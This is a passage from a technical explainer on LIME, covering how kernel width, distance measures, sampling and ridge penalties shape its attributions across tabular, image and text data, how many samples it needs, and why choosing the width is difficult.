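This is the same difference of averages as before. Setting q = 1/(pc) turns it into the mean of f with feature j in its original bin, minus the mean with j in another bin. Each other feature stays in its original bin with probability

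q = 1 / (1 + (p − 1) · exp(−1/(2ν²)))

For tables, only the range of q differs. With the default four bins, a feature stays in its original bin in a quarter of unweighted samples, so q falls from 1 at very small widths to 1/4 at very large ones. The large-width limit for tables is therefore not the Banzhaf value, which requires q = 1/2.

The theorem does not depend on how the model works inside, so it applies to forests, kernel methods and neural networks. It also shows that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest's explanation is therefore the average of its trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise.

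A feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero because the coefficient is a difference of two averages, and moving the feature to another bin leaves them equal. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a kernel model of wine quality that did not use the last six features.

Because a linear model is additive, the kernel width does not affect its LIME coefficients. Each coefficient is the slope λ_j times the difference given by the feature's mean value in the bin containing the explained instance minus its mean value across the other bins. This difference varies between features, so the coefficients may rank features in a different order than the slopes do.

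The factor can also be zero. If the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and LIME uses five bins, the values in the middle bin average 0, and so do the values in the other four bins combined. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this case with ten features and an input in the centre of the range. LIME's coefficients showed clear effects with four bins but were all close to zero with five, and no choice of width could have fixed this.

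The width matters again for models with interactions. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel model of wine quality at many widths, running LIME 100 times with 1,000 samples. One of the four coefficients they plotted changed sign as the width grew, which they call worrying.

They recommend large widths and consider the library's default satisfactory. The default is already close to the wide limit. With 13 features, q is 0.263 at the default width and 0.25 when all samples count equally, so the kernel barely alters the result.

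At large widths, LIME can give a feature a nonzero coefficient even when changing that feature alone never changes the output. Suppose a model has two features, each divided into four bins, and outputs 1 in a single cell of the resulting grid and 0 everywhere else. The explained input shares that cell's bin for feature 1 but not for feature 2. The output can change only if feature 2 changes bins, so the leave-one-out attribution of feature 1 is 0. Its LIME coefficient, however, is 0.25 at a very large width and 0.22 at the default width for two features. Garreau and von Luxburg point out this behavior themselves. They do not consider it desirable, and they expect it to be less visible with many features.

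#### If distances use the actual values

The width does affect explanations of linear models in the version of LIME from *Explaining the Explainer*, which computes the weights from distances between the actual values. Garreau and von Luxburg used this version to explain f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, eight of them unused. At a width of 1, the coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the true slopes are 10 and −10. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ was zero.

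As the kernel width grows, the centre of the weighted samples moves from the input's value to the training mean. If it passes through the middle of the bin, the coefficient is zero at that width and has opposite signs at smaller and larger widths.

For example, suppose the training values follow a standard normal distribution and the model is a straight line with slope 1. An input value of 0.6 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. LIME's coefficient for that bin is negative at kernel widths below 0.88 and positive at widths above it.

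### What changes for images and text

Image LIME uses the fair coin tosses of the derivation above, but with cosine distance. The weight still depends only on how many patches are off, but it is no longer a product with one factor per patch. The weighting therefore makes the patches slightly correlated. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the resulting formula, in which the coefficient of one patch also involves averages for all the others. At very large widths these extra terms vanish, and their formula becomes

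2 · (mean of f with patch j on − mean of f)

With fair coin tosses, this is the Banzhaf value.

Their example of a shape detector shows how the limits differ. The detector outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise, and LIME paints removed patches black. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1. If it spans m patches, each gets about 1/2^(m−1) at large widths, which is 0.125 for four patches. Leave-one-out would give each of the four patches 1, because removing any of them destroys the shape. Neither number is wrong, and the Banzhaf value is lower because the other three patches are rarely all present when LIME removes half of the picture at random.

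For a model that is linear in the pixels, a patch's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the original and the replacement value. Again, this doesn't depend on the width. Garreau and Mardaoui used this result to compare LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's gradient along a straight path between the original image and a replacement image. They compared the top five patches under each method for 1,000 images per model. The overlap, measured as the number of shared patches divided by the number of distinct patches in the two lists, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Random choice would give about 0.05. With default settings, then, LIME roughly matches integrated gradients for simple, smooth models, but the agreement weakens as models become more complex.

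Text LIME keeps the sampling rule of the 2016 paper, in which every number of removed words is equally likely. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, showed that the coefficients again approach a fixed vector, and that the wide limit is roughly proportional to

(mean of f when word j is present) − (typical mean of f when another word is present)

For text, LIME's coefficients at very large widths differ from Banzhaf values. LIME samples nearly complete and nearly empty texts as often as half-empty ones, so the presence of one word is correlated with the presence of others even before any weighting. If a model outputs 1 only when four particular words are all present, LIME gives each of them a coefficient of about 0.20 in a long text, compared with 0.125 for the equivalent image detector.

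The text analysis also covers models that are linear in TF-IDF scores, which rate a word by how often it occurs in the document and how rare it is elsewhere. At large widths, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's score and its coefficient in the model. The factor exceeds 1 because the scores are normalised, so deleting some words raises the scores of those that remain. For a model that returns one word's score, leave-one-out gives that word a factor of exactly 1. LIME's attributions can therefore depend on the width even when the model looks linear to its developer.

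The sign of a coefficient can also change with the width. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" against the width, on a scale where the default is 0.25. The coefficient was negative at widths around 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

The table compares the three versions. The third column gives the average share of features left unchanged, with the default weights applied, for tabular data with 13 columns, an image with 50 patches and a long text.

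| Data | Sampling rule | Share unchanged at default width | Limit at very large widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | each feature stays in its bin with probability 1/4 | 26% | difference of means with q = 1/4 |
| Images | each patch stays with probability 1/2 | 52% | Banzhaf value |
| Text | every number of deletions equally likely | 70% | a different average, described above |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the default widths bring LIME close to the Banzhaf value for images, text and tables. Their calculation samples every subset with equal probability and uses cosine distance for all three, which matches only the image version of LIME. For text, it also uses the default width of 25 but leaves out the factor of 100 by which LIME multiplies the distance. The conclusion holds for images with many patches. For tables, the default width brings LIME close to a different limit, and for text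 the kernel still has a substantial effect.

### Do the coefficients vanish at small widths?

Garreau and von Luxburg state that all coefficients tend to zero as the width shrinks, whereas Lin and colleagues argue that they tend to leave-one-out values. These claims conflict even though they concern different versions of LIME, because the formula for tabular data also leads to leave-one-out values.

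In that formula, pc − 1 appears in both denominators and tends to zero as the width does. Both terms therefore grow without bound, but they have opposite signs and their growth cancels, leaving a difference of averages with q = 1. This difference is leave-one-out for binned data, meaning the mean of f with every feature in its original bin minus the mean with only feature j moved to another bin. The result for linear models confirms that the coefficients need not tend to zero as the width shrinks, because for those models they do not depend on the width.

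For images and text, Lin and colleagues calculated LIME's coefficients from all subsets at a series of shrinking widths and found that the gap between these coefficients and leave-one-out closed, but they did not prove the limit. The gap closes because the surrogate has d + 1 adjustable numbers, an intercept and d coefficients, which is enough to match the model on d + 1 inputs. At a tiny width, the original input far outweighs the d versions with one feature missing, and these far outweigh all the rest. The best surrogate therefore matches the model exactly on those d + 1 inputs, which makes each coefficient equal to leave-one-out. This argument holds for any distance that grows with the number of removed features.

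The narrow-width result holds only if the sampling rule includes the original input. Mardaoui and Garreau's rule for text always deletes at least one word, so the complete text never occurs in their analysis. The narrow limit then replaces f(all features) with a value extrapolated from texts with one or two words missing. This shifts every coefficient by the same amount, which preserves the order of the words but can change the signs of their coefficients. The library's code avoids the problem by adding the unaltered text as an extra row.

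In practice, LIME's coefficients go to zero at very small widths because of the ridge penalty, as in Gaudel and colleagues' wine example. Garreau and von Luxburg's plots also show coefficients of zero at the smallest widths, but those runs used 1,000 samples and the library's penalty, whereas the formula assumes unlimited samples and no penalty.

The two-feature example shows how the sample count affects the width at which the penalty takes over. Suppose N samples fall equally on the four versions of the input, and the ridge penalty λ applies to the coefficients but not to the intercept. With t = exp(−1/σ²), ridge regression multiplies each coefficient by

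Nt / (Nt + 4λ)

The table gives the coefficient of z₁ with λ = 1, the library's default.

| Kernel width σ | No penalty | Penalty, N = 5,000 | Penalty, N = 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As the width shrinks, the limit of LIME's coefficient depends on whether the sample count is fixed or goes to infinity first. If the sample count is fixed, the penalty eventually dominates and the coefficient goes to zero. If the sample count goes to infinity at each width before the width shrinks, the coefficient goes to the leave-one-out value. Lin and colleagues' leave-one-out result is right for the formula, and Garreau and von Luxburg's result of zero describes what the software returns.

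Removing the penalty would not be enough to give leave-one-out in practice. With 13 binned features, only about one random sample in 1.7 million changes exactly one feature, so a run of 5,000 samples will almost never contain the comparisons required for leave-one-out. An unpenalised fit at a tiny width would depend on the few samples that happened to change the least. Someone who wants leave-one-out for a text or an image can calculate it directly with d + 1 queries to the model, without a kernel or random sampling.

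Gaudel and colleagues instead changed the samples. Their variant, S-LIME, can switch a feature partly off, for example by blending an image patch with black. It draws samples that lie about as far from the input as the chosen width and weights them equally, so the fit no longer depends on a single point when the width is small. For a smooth model, the coefficients approach the gradient, which is the model's rate of change at the input, as the width shrinks, as in the cubic example. A random forest is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and S-LIME's coefficients also go to zero at small widths. These zeros correctly describe the model near the input, although Gaudel and colleagues consider such an explanation too local to be useful.

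## How many samples does LIME need?

The attribution from a single LIME run is the value that unlimited samples would give at the chosen kernel width, plus a random error that changes with the seed. Drawing more samples reduces only the random error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. If a user raises the sample count until reruns agree, the result is precise for that kernel width, but reruns at another width may agree just as closely on a different attribution.

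Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because the samples are weighted. The reading notes *understanding lime* object that this robustness depends on the choice of weights. That choice matters because the weights determine how many of the samples meaningfully affect the explanation.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

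n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If all N weights are equal, it is N. If one sample has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

Suppose a model has one feature, and LIME spreads 5,000 samples evenly between −10 and 10, or 250 per unit of length. The input is at 0, and the kernel gives a sample at x the weight w = exp(−x²/(2s²)), with s = 0.1. Then Σw is 250 · s√(2π), or about 62.7, and Σw² is 250 · s√π, or about 44.3. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 89, so the 5,000 model runs give about as much information as 89 equally weighted samples.

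With two features, the same 5,000 samples cover a square with sides of 20, and the effective sample size falls to 1.6, too few to fit a surrogate with an intercept and two slopes. Raising the effective sample size back to 89 would take about 280,000 samples with two features and about 16 million with three. With d features, halving a narrow kernel width multiplies the required sample count by 2^d.

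At the library's default settings, the weighting only slightly reduces the effective number of samples. For a table with 13 binned features, 5,000 samples count as about 4,940, and for an image with 50 patches, 1,000 count as about 950. A narrower kernel reduces the number much more. For an input at the centre of 13 standardised, unbinned features, 5,000 samples count as about 4,550 at the default width of 2.70, about 160 at a width of 0.75, and about one at 0.1, as in the wine example.

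A sample count therefore means little without a kernel width. Narrowing the kernel to get a more local explanation while leaving N at 5,000 also changes the precision of the fit, possibly by a factor of many thousands.

### Why does a deterministic model give noisy explanations?

If the black-box model always gives the same output for the same input, the random error comes only from LIME's sampling. A straight line cannot match the outputs exactly, so the best line depends on which points LIME draws. The size of the error depends on both this misfit and the effective sample size.

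The cubic example from earlier, f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0, shows how the two interact. The table assumes 5,000 random samples between −10 and 10. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the slope. The last column adds fine irregularities with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the curve, to imitate a jagged model such as a random forest.

| Kernel width s | Slope with unlimited samples | Effective sample size | Standard error, smooth curve | Standard error, jagged curve |
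|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.97 | 89 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 443 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 886 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | +9 | 1,772 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The 2016 remark holds on the smooth curve. Narrowing the kernel lowers the error even though fewer samples carry much weight, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. On the jagged curve, the irregularities remain at any neighbourhood size, and the error at s = 0.1 is about ten times the error at 0.5. At s = 2, drawing 20,000 samples instead of 5,000 would halve the error to 0.07, but the slope would stay at +9.

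*LIME and Sampling*, by Gruber, found the same dependence on roughness in trained models. Gruber explained ten points from a dataset ten times each and averaged the standard deviations of the attributions. On Boston house-price and bicycle-rental data, the attributions became steadier as Gruber made a random forest smoother by increasing the number of trees from 1 to 91 and raising the minimum number of training points per leaf. With XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, the attributions became less stable for as long as extra trees reduced the training error.

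Larger sample counts improved stability throughout Gruber's tests, while the number of features had no clear effect. The example with two and three features suggests that it should matter, but Gruber kept the default kernel width. LIME's defaults keep a typical weight about the same as features are added, so the effective sample size does not fall sharply. In a separate example with a very narrow kernel, every sample received zero weight and the explanation failed completely. DEEL warns in the documentation of its implementation that a width unsuited to the input size can likewise bring all the weights close to zero, giving poor results or no valid number.

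### What changes when only the seed changes?

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much LIME's heat maps depend on the random seed. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small changes to pixels. They divided each image into 50 patches and compared the map from one seed with the maps from four others. Their main measure was the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.71 and 0.67 for their resistant versions. Maps made with 500 samples also differed from those made with 1,000.

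A second measure, which compares the edges in two maps, gave high similarity scores. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the patch outlines, which stay the same in every run. Two maps can therefore look alike even when their patches have different colours.

The changes also affected how well the maps located the main object. For ResNet-50, the average localisation error was 0.30, and the error for a typical image had a standard deviation of 0.16 across seeds. Bansal and colleagues point out that this variation doesn't show up in the dataset averages that papers usually report.

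Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, the choice of settings, and variation across inputs in how credible the explanations make the model look. To study the first two, they built a dataset with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions, each with three features that determined the label. (As printed, their labeling rule would label every point 1, so the experiment must have used a different threshold or scale.) They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, picked one point per region, and ran LIME 100 times on each, recording the top three features.

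The selected features varied from run to run, but the larger problem was that LIME tended to select the features that divide the data into regions, even where other features determined the label. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the samples tenfold in one region, LIME recovered the three correct features for the random forest. For the gradient-boosted model, it recovered much of their signal, but one of the dividing features still appeared. More samples at the original spread would only have made LIME select the wrong features more consistently.

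Their third source of uncertainty is harder to interpret. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs, and for another it selected uninformative words. The second explanation may be faulty, or it may accurately describe a classifier that relies on uninformative words, like the one that relied on "Posting".

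Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They ran LIME 50 times for each of two high-risk defendants, and it consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. They call these explanations trustworthy because the results varied little between runs and agreed across the two defendants. That consistency shows that the random error was small, but their synthetic data show that LIME can also repeatedly favour the wrong features.

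### GLIME's account of the instability

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, reported more severe instability. They explained one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes ten times, changing the random seed but keeping the division into patches fixed. They compared the 20 highest-rated patches from each run using the Jaccard index, the number of patches two lists share divided by the number of distinct patches across the two lists.

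For the ResNet18 classifier and a kernel width of 0.25, the index averaged about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. In one example, two seeds gave an index below 0.4 with 16,384 samples each, so their lists shared at most 11 of 20 patches. Two random lists of 20 from an image with 40 patches would share ten on average. The weighted R² was also close to zero, so the surrogates explained almost none of the weighted variation in the classifier's output.

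Tan and colleagues trace this to tiny weights. They give a copy with k patches removed a weight of exp(−k/σ²). For an image with 20 patches, a typical copy is missing ten, so at σ = 0.25 its weight is exp(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. A copy missing one patch still has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and only about 2 in 100,000 random copies are missing one patch or none. The ridge penalty then dominates, as it did in the wine example.

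The penalty makes the coefficients small, and the uneven weights make their order change with the seed. Among 16,384 random copies of an image with 40 patches, the one closest to the original usually lacks about eight patches. Each additional missing patch makes a copy's weight about nine million times smaller, so the ranking depends on which patches are missing from one or two copies, and that changes with the seed.

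An experiment by Tan and colleagues fits this reading. Removing the penalty improved stability only slightly, but keeping it and giving all samples equal weight made LIME clearly more stable at small kernel widths.

### Sampling nearby inputs directly

*GLIME* addresses this by drawing samples with the biased coin from the derivation of LIME's coefficients and weighting them equally. As N grows, this version, GLIME-Binomial, approaches the same coefficients as LIME with Euclidean distance, but without running the model on copies with negligible weight.

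GLIME-Binomial can need far fewer samples than ordinary LIME. At σ = 0.5, it removes each patch in about one sample in 56, so it removes each patch about 18 times in 1,000 samples. With 20 patches, ordinary LIME needs roughly 500,000 samples at the same width to gain one effective sample.

Tan and colleagues also tested GLIME-Gauss, which adds normally distributed noise to the input instead of removing patches. The table gives the average Jaccard index of the top 20 patches for both versions.

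| Width σ | GLIME-Binomial, 128 samples | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 128 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The nearly perfect scores of GLIME-Binomial at σ = 0.25 are probably meaningless. At that width, each patch has about a one in nine million chance of being removed in a given sample. For an image with 40 patches, the chance that 1,024 samples include even one removal is about 0.5%. Almost every run therefore contains only copies of the original image, which give no information about any patch. The coefficients are tied, so the software can break the ties the same way each time. This weakens the claim that 200 to 400 samples are enough for GLIME-Binomial at that width.

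GLIME-Gauss does not have this problem, because noise changes every sample. But with many samples, adding noise to the raw input gives the model's average gradient around the input, as in the cubic example. That gradient describes the effect of slightly altering the image, whereas LIME estimates the effect of removing parts of it.

### Does the account apply to LIME's defaults?

The weight of 10⁻⁷⁰ depends on the distance measure. A typical weight shrinks as the number of patches grows with the Euclidean distance in *GLIME*'s formula, but not with cosine distance. With cosine distance and a width of 0.25, a copy that has lost half of its patches has a weight of about 0.25 in the 2016 form of the kernel and about 0.50 in the library's form.

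In an appendix, Tan and colleagues state that they used Euclidean distance, following the 2016 paper's suggestion for images, so the tiny weights did occur in their experiments. Even if their code kept the library's kernel, the weight would be about 10⁻³⁵, which is also negligible. But the library's default distance for images is cosine, so the experiments combine a default width with a distance measure it was not set for, as did the earlier comparison of Manhattan and Euclidean distance. They show what happens when width and distance do not match, not that LIME's default settings produce explanations this unstable.

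The default settings still leave considerable random error. The row for σ = 5 roughly indicates its size, because GLIME-Binomial then keeps each patch with a probability of 0.51, which is close to LIME's method of keeping patches by a fair coin flip and weighting the samples nearly equally. With 1,024 samples, about the library's default for images, the index is 0.66, so two runs share about 16 of their top 20 patches. This is ordinary sampling error, and drawing more samples reduces it. The results of Bansal and colleagues also support this if, as they state, they left LIME's other settings at the defaults, although their description of the method mentions a Euclidean distance.

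### What sample counts does the theory guarantee?

Both methods come with a bound, a number of samples that is enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. For GLIME-Binomial with d patches, Tan and colleagues prove a bound of the order

ε⁻² · d⁵ · exp(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

For ordinary LIME with Euclidean distance, the proof in their appendix adds a factor of 2^(4d), or about 10²⁴ for 20 patches. The main text states a larger bound, with a factor of 2^(8d). They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples.

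These bounds show how many samples are enough, not how many are necessary, so a larger bound doesn't prove that more samples are needed. The proof for LIME also replaces the factor (1 + exp(−1/σ²))^(d−2) with its smallest possible value, 1, which is accurate only for narrow kernels. At σ = 5 and with 20 patches, the factor is actually about 180,000. LIME does need exponentially many samples at small widths, where nearly all samples have negligible weight, but at large widths the exponential growth in the bound comes mostly from this replacement.

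For cosine distance without a ridge penalty, Garreau and Mardaoui prove a bound that grows with d⁷ instead of exponentially. This is consistent with the difference in weights, because adding patches does not push typical copies further away under cosine distance. Their bound also contains the factor exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, that factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, and they acknowledge that the guarantee is poor for small widths or many patches. The bound for GLIME-Binomial contains the same factor. The theorems show that the coefficients converge as N grows, but the bounds are too large to help choose N.

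### When to stop sampling

An estimate of the random error is more useful in practice. When LIME explains an image by keeping or hiding each superpixel with a fair coin toss, and the samples have nearly equal weights, the standard error of one coefficient is about 2τ/√N, where N is the number of samples and τ is the typical misfit between the surrogate and the model. If τ is 0.1 on the probability scale, the error is about 0.016 with DEEL's default of 150 samples, 0.006 with the LIME library's 1,000, and 0.003 with DIANNA's 5,000.

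Ranking two patches takes more precision than detecting that they matter. If their coefficients differ by 0.005, LIME needs about 13,000 samples to make the difference twice its standard error. Half that difference would require four times as many. Coefficients near the bottom of a list often differ by very little, so their order can keep changing long after the top has settled.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) turned this reasoning into a stopping rule. They call their method S-LIME, but it is unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues' variant of the same name. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. Before accepting a choice, it compares the best candidate's correlation c₁ with the runner-up's, c₂, and requires

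c₁ − c₂ > z_α · √(2v/n)

Here v is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, n is the sample count, and z_α is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 accounts for the random error in a second run as well as in the first. If the gap is too small, S-LIME draws more samples and starts again, with a new count of

n′ = n · (z_α / z)²

where z is the value the current gap would pass. If 1,000 samples give z = 0.8, for example, S-LIME increases the count to about 4,200.

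Zhou and colleagues compared S-LIME with ordinary LIME on a random forest for breast-cancer diagnosis and on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records. The network had 600 inputs, 25 measurements for each hour. They ran each method 20 times and calculated the average Jaccard index for the first feature, the first two features, and so on. LIME used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer data and 100,000 for the sepsis data.

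| Features compared | Cancer, LIME | Cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis patient 1, LIME | Sepsis patient 1, S-LIME | Sepsis patient 2, LIME | Sepsis patient 2, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| First 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| First 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| First 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
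| First 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

With one feature per list, the index is the share of pairs of runs that have the same top feature. For the first sepsis patient, runs of ordinary LIME had the same top feature in only 37% of pairs, which would make a single explanation close to useless to a doctor. Much of the improvement probably comes from drawing up to 100 times as many samples, and a comparison with LIME at the same sample count would have shown how much the test itself contributes. The test is mainly useful for stopping early when the features are easy to separate.

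S-LIME needs the upper limit on the sample count because no number of samples can separate two features with exactly equal effects. The confidence level also applies to each choice separately, so with five choices at 95% each, the probability that all five repeat could be as low as about 77%.

Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the order is right. Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a known formula that includes the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂), at a point where x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.49. They expected x₁ to rank just ahead of x₂, but the slopes there are about 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂, so the true order is the reverse. S-LIME scored a perfect 1.00 for consistency, but it would get that score for either order as long as the runs agreed.

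*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. Its version of LIME gives each attribution a credible interval, a range that contains the value with a stated probability under the Bayesian model's assumptions. The user chooses how narrow the interval should be, and the method estimates from a first batch of samples how many more it needs. The intervals are useful to readers who care about the size of an attribution, while S-LIME's test covers only which features enter the explanation and in what order. Neither method corrects a poor choice of kernel width.

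Gruber recommends a simpler check: running LIME several times, averaging the results and using their spread as a confidence interval. Averaging ten runs works about as well as one run with ten times the samples if the ridge penalty is negligible. In the two-feature example from the previous section, with σ = 0.3, the coefficient of z₁ is 1.00 without a penalty but 0.02 with a penalty and 5,000 samples. Averaging ten such runs still gives 0.02, whereas a single run with 50,000 samples gives 0.16. The penalty shrinks the coefficient in the same way in every run, so the runs agree closely and a narrow interval here would be misleading.

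Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but keeps whatever error that seed produced. A variant called DLIME also removes the randomness, by fitting the surrogate to existing training data near the input. Zhou and colleagues note that this requires access to the training data and works less well when few points lie nearby.

### Choosing the samples by design

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to estimate a slope. *Green LIME* replaces it with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing the most informative set of measurements when their number is fixed. The aim is to reduce computation, since 5,000 samples require 5,000 extra model runs for every explanation.

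The method looks for a D-optimal design, which minimizes the joint uncertainty of the coefficients. For one feature, the design has two points equally far from the input, one on each side. In an illustration with two features and a kernel width of 0.25, it has four points, each about two kernel widths from the input. Querying a deterministic model again at the same point gives no new information, so the method scatters the remaining samples closely around the design points. It also includes the original input, as LIME does.

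*Green LIME* tests this on a one-feature polynomial of degree 5. It explains 11 points 100 times each, with only ten samples per run and the same kernel width for both methods. The designed samples lowered the weighted squared error by 0.02% to 21% at ten of the 11 points. At the last point, on the edge of the range, the error was 35% higher.

The designed samples have a clearer advantage in the correlation between surrogate and curve. With one feature, the surrogate is a straight line, so its correlation with the curve depends only on the sign of its slope. At the point with the narrowest kernel (width 0.01), the average correlation was 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for the designed samples. LIME's slope must therefore have had the wrong sign in about 30% of runs. The two methods had equal correlations at five of the 11 points.

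Ten samples are far fewer than LIME normally uses, so the test favours the designed samples. The test also doesn't show how the method performs with many features, where the design needs more points and is harder to find. The kernel width has to be known before the design can be calculated, and *Green LIME* took its widths from a procedure that runs LIME repeatedly, which cancels much of the reduction in computation. At some points, drawing more samples increased the error under both methods. *Green LIME* attributes this to neighbourhoods too wide for a straight line to fit well. In its account, the original input counts for less in the fit as N grows, so the line moves away from the prediction it is supposed to explain.

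## Why is choosing the settings called an art, and can it be automated?

Drawing more samples makes an attribution more precise at a given kernel width, but the user still has to choose the width. That choice is called an art because it rests on judgement, as researchers have not agreed on any quantity that shows which width is best. Slack (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, counts hard-to-choose settings as a drawback of methods like LIME and adds that it is hard to tell when an explanation is good. Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME* (2025), write that most definitions of the neighbourhood rely on trial and error or on a fixed weighting rule.

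The sample count is easier to automate than the kernel width, because a user can specify the precision they want. In Slack's example, a user asks for a 95% credible interval 0.01 wide for one image, and the program calculates that this requires 7,634 samples. A user can't choose the kernel width this way, because it determines which quantity LIME estimates.

Philipp Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, compares the problem to drawing a smooth density curve from data, which also requires choosing a kernel width. People judge that width by experience and by how they expect the curve to look. This can work for a plot of one variable, but a model with many features cannot be inspected by eye in the same way. Molnar's chapter *LIME* adds that a unit of distance in one feature may not be comparable to a unit in another. Scaling every feature by its standard deviation gives them a common unit, but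 the black-box model's output may still change much faster along one feature than along another.

### Trying widths until the explanation makes sense

Molnar considers the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem. He advises users to try different kernel settings for each application and see whether the explanations make sense, and regrets that this is "the best advice I can give".

The advice is circular. People use LIME to find out whether a model works as they think it should, so they cannot also use their expectations to decide which explanation to believe. In the newsgroup example, the explanation that made no sense was useful because it exposed a flaw in the classifier. A user who kept adjusting the width until religious words ranked highest might have missed the flaw.

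Two users with opposite expectations can also each find a width that confirms what they already thought. For the cubic model at x = 0, the slope is negative at widths below 1 and positive at widths above 1. Zhao and colleagues call trial and error the best strategy available but warn that it is open to error and bias. It also makes it easy for a company to deliberately play down a feature's role by reporting the width at which the feature's coefficient is smallest.

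Some checks on the kernel width do not depend on what explanation the user expects. If every coefficient is zero, or if reruns give conflicting explanations, the width is unusable whatever the model does. These checks rule out some widths but give no basis for choosing among the rest.

### Why not take the width with the best fit?

Choosing the kernel width with the highest R² can mislead, even though the surrogate is supposed to match the black-box model. Kopper explains that at an extremely small width, "local" refers to a single observation, which many surrogates fit almost perfectly.

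For the cubic model f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0, the R² given earlier is only about ⅔ · s⁴ below 1 when the width s is small. Halving the width reduces this gap to a sixteenth of its size, so a search for the best fit would keep narrowing the neighbourhood indefinitely.

With LIME's default ridge penalty, the search does stop, but only because the penalty dominates the fit at small widths and lowers R². The best-fitting width in this case depends on how many samples the user draws. With 5,000 samples spread evenly between −10 and 10, R² peaks at a width of about 0.29, and with 500,000 it peaks at about 0.12.

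At another input, the same score leads to the opposite extreme. The curve reaches the bottom of a dip at x = 1, where its slope is zero. Around that point, the best line has slope 3s², and

R² = 3s² / (6 + 5s²)

At s = 0.1, the line is almost flat, as it should be at the bottom of a dip, and its typical error is only 0.04. But R² is 0.005, because it measures the share of the variation that a line reproduces, and the little variation here is nearly all curvature. R² then rises steadily towards 0.6 as the width increases. A search for the highest R² would therefore pick the widest neighbourhood available, where x appears to have a large positive effect.

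Tuning on fresh test samples does not solve the problem either. In ordinary prediction, the analyst knows which cases the model has to predict. A LIME user can create unlimited test samples but must decide how far from the input they should lie. Suppose the user draws them from a normal distribution centred on x = 0 with standard deviation t, and scores every kernel width on them. The line with the lowest error has slope 3t² − 3, and only the width s = t produces it, so the tuning returns the spread the user chose. Cross-validation is better suited to the more modest task of finding a plausible range of widths, which is what Zhao and colleagues suggest using it for.

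### Balancing fit against stability

In the simulations, sampling noise set the lower limit of the good widths, so Kopper recommends the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients. To find it, a user runs LIME many times at each of several widths, measures how much the coefficients vary, and picks the smallest width at which the variation is acceptable.

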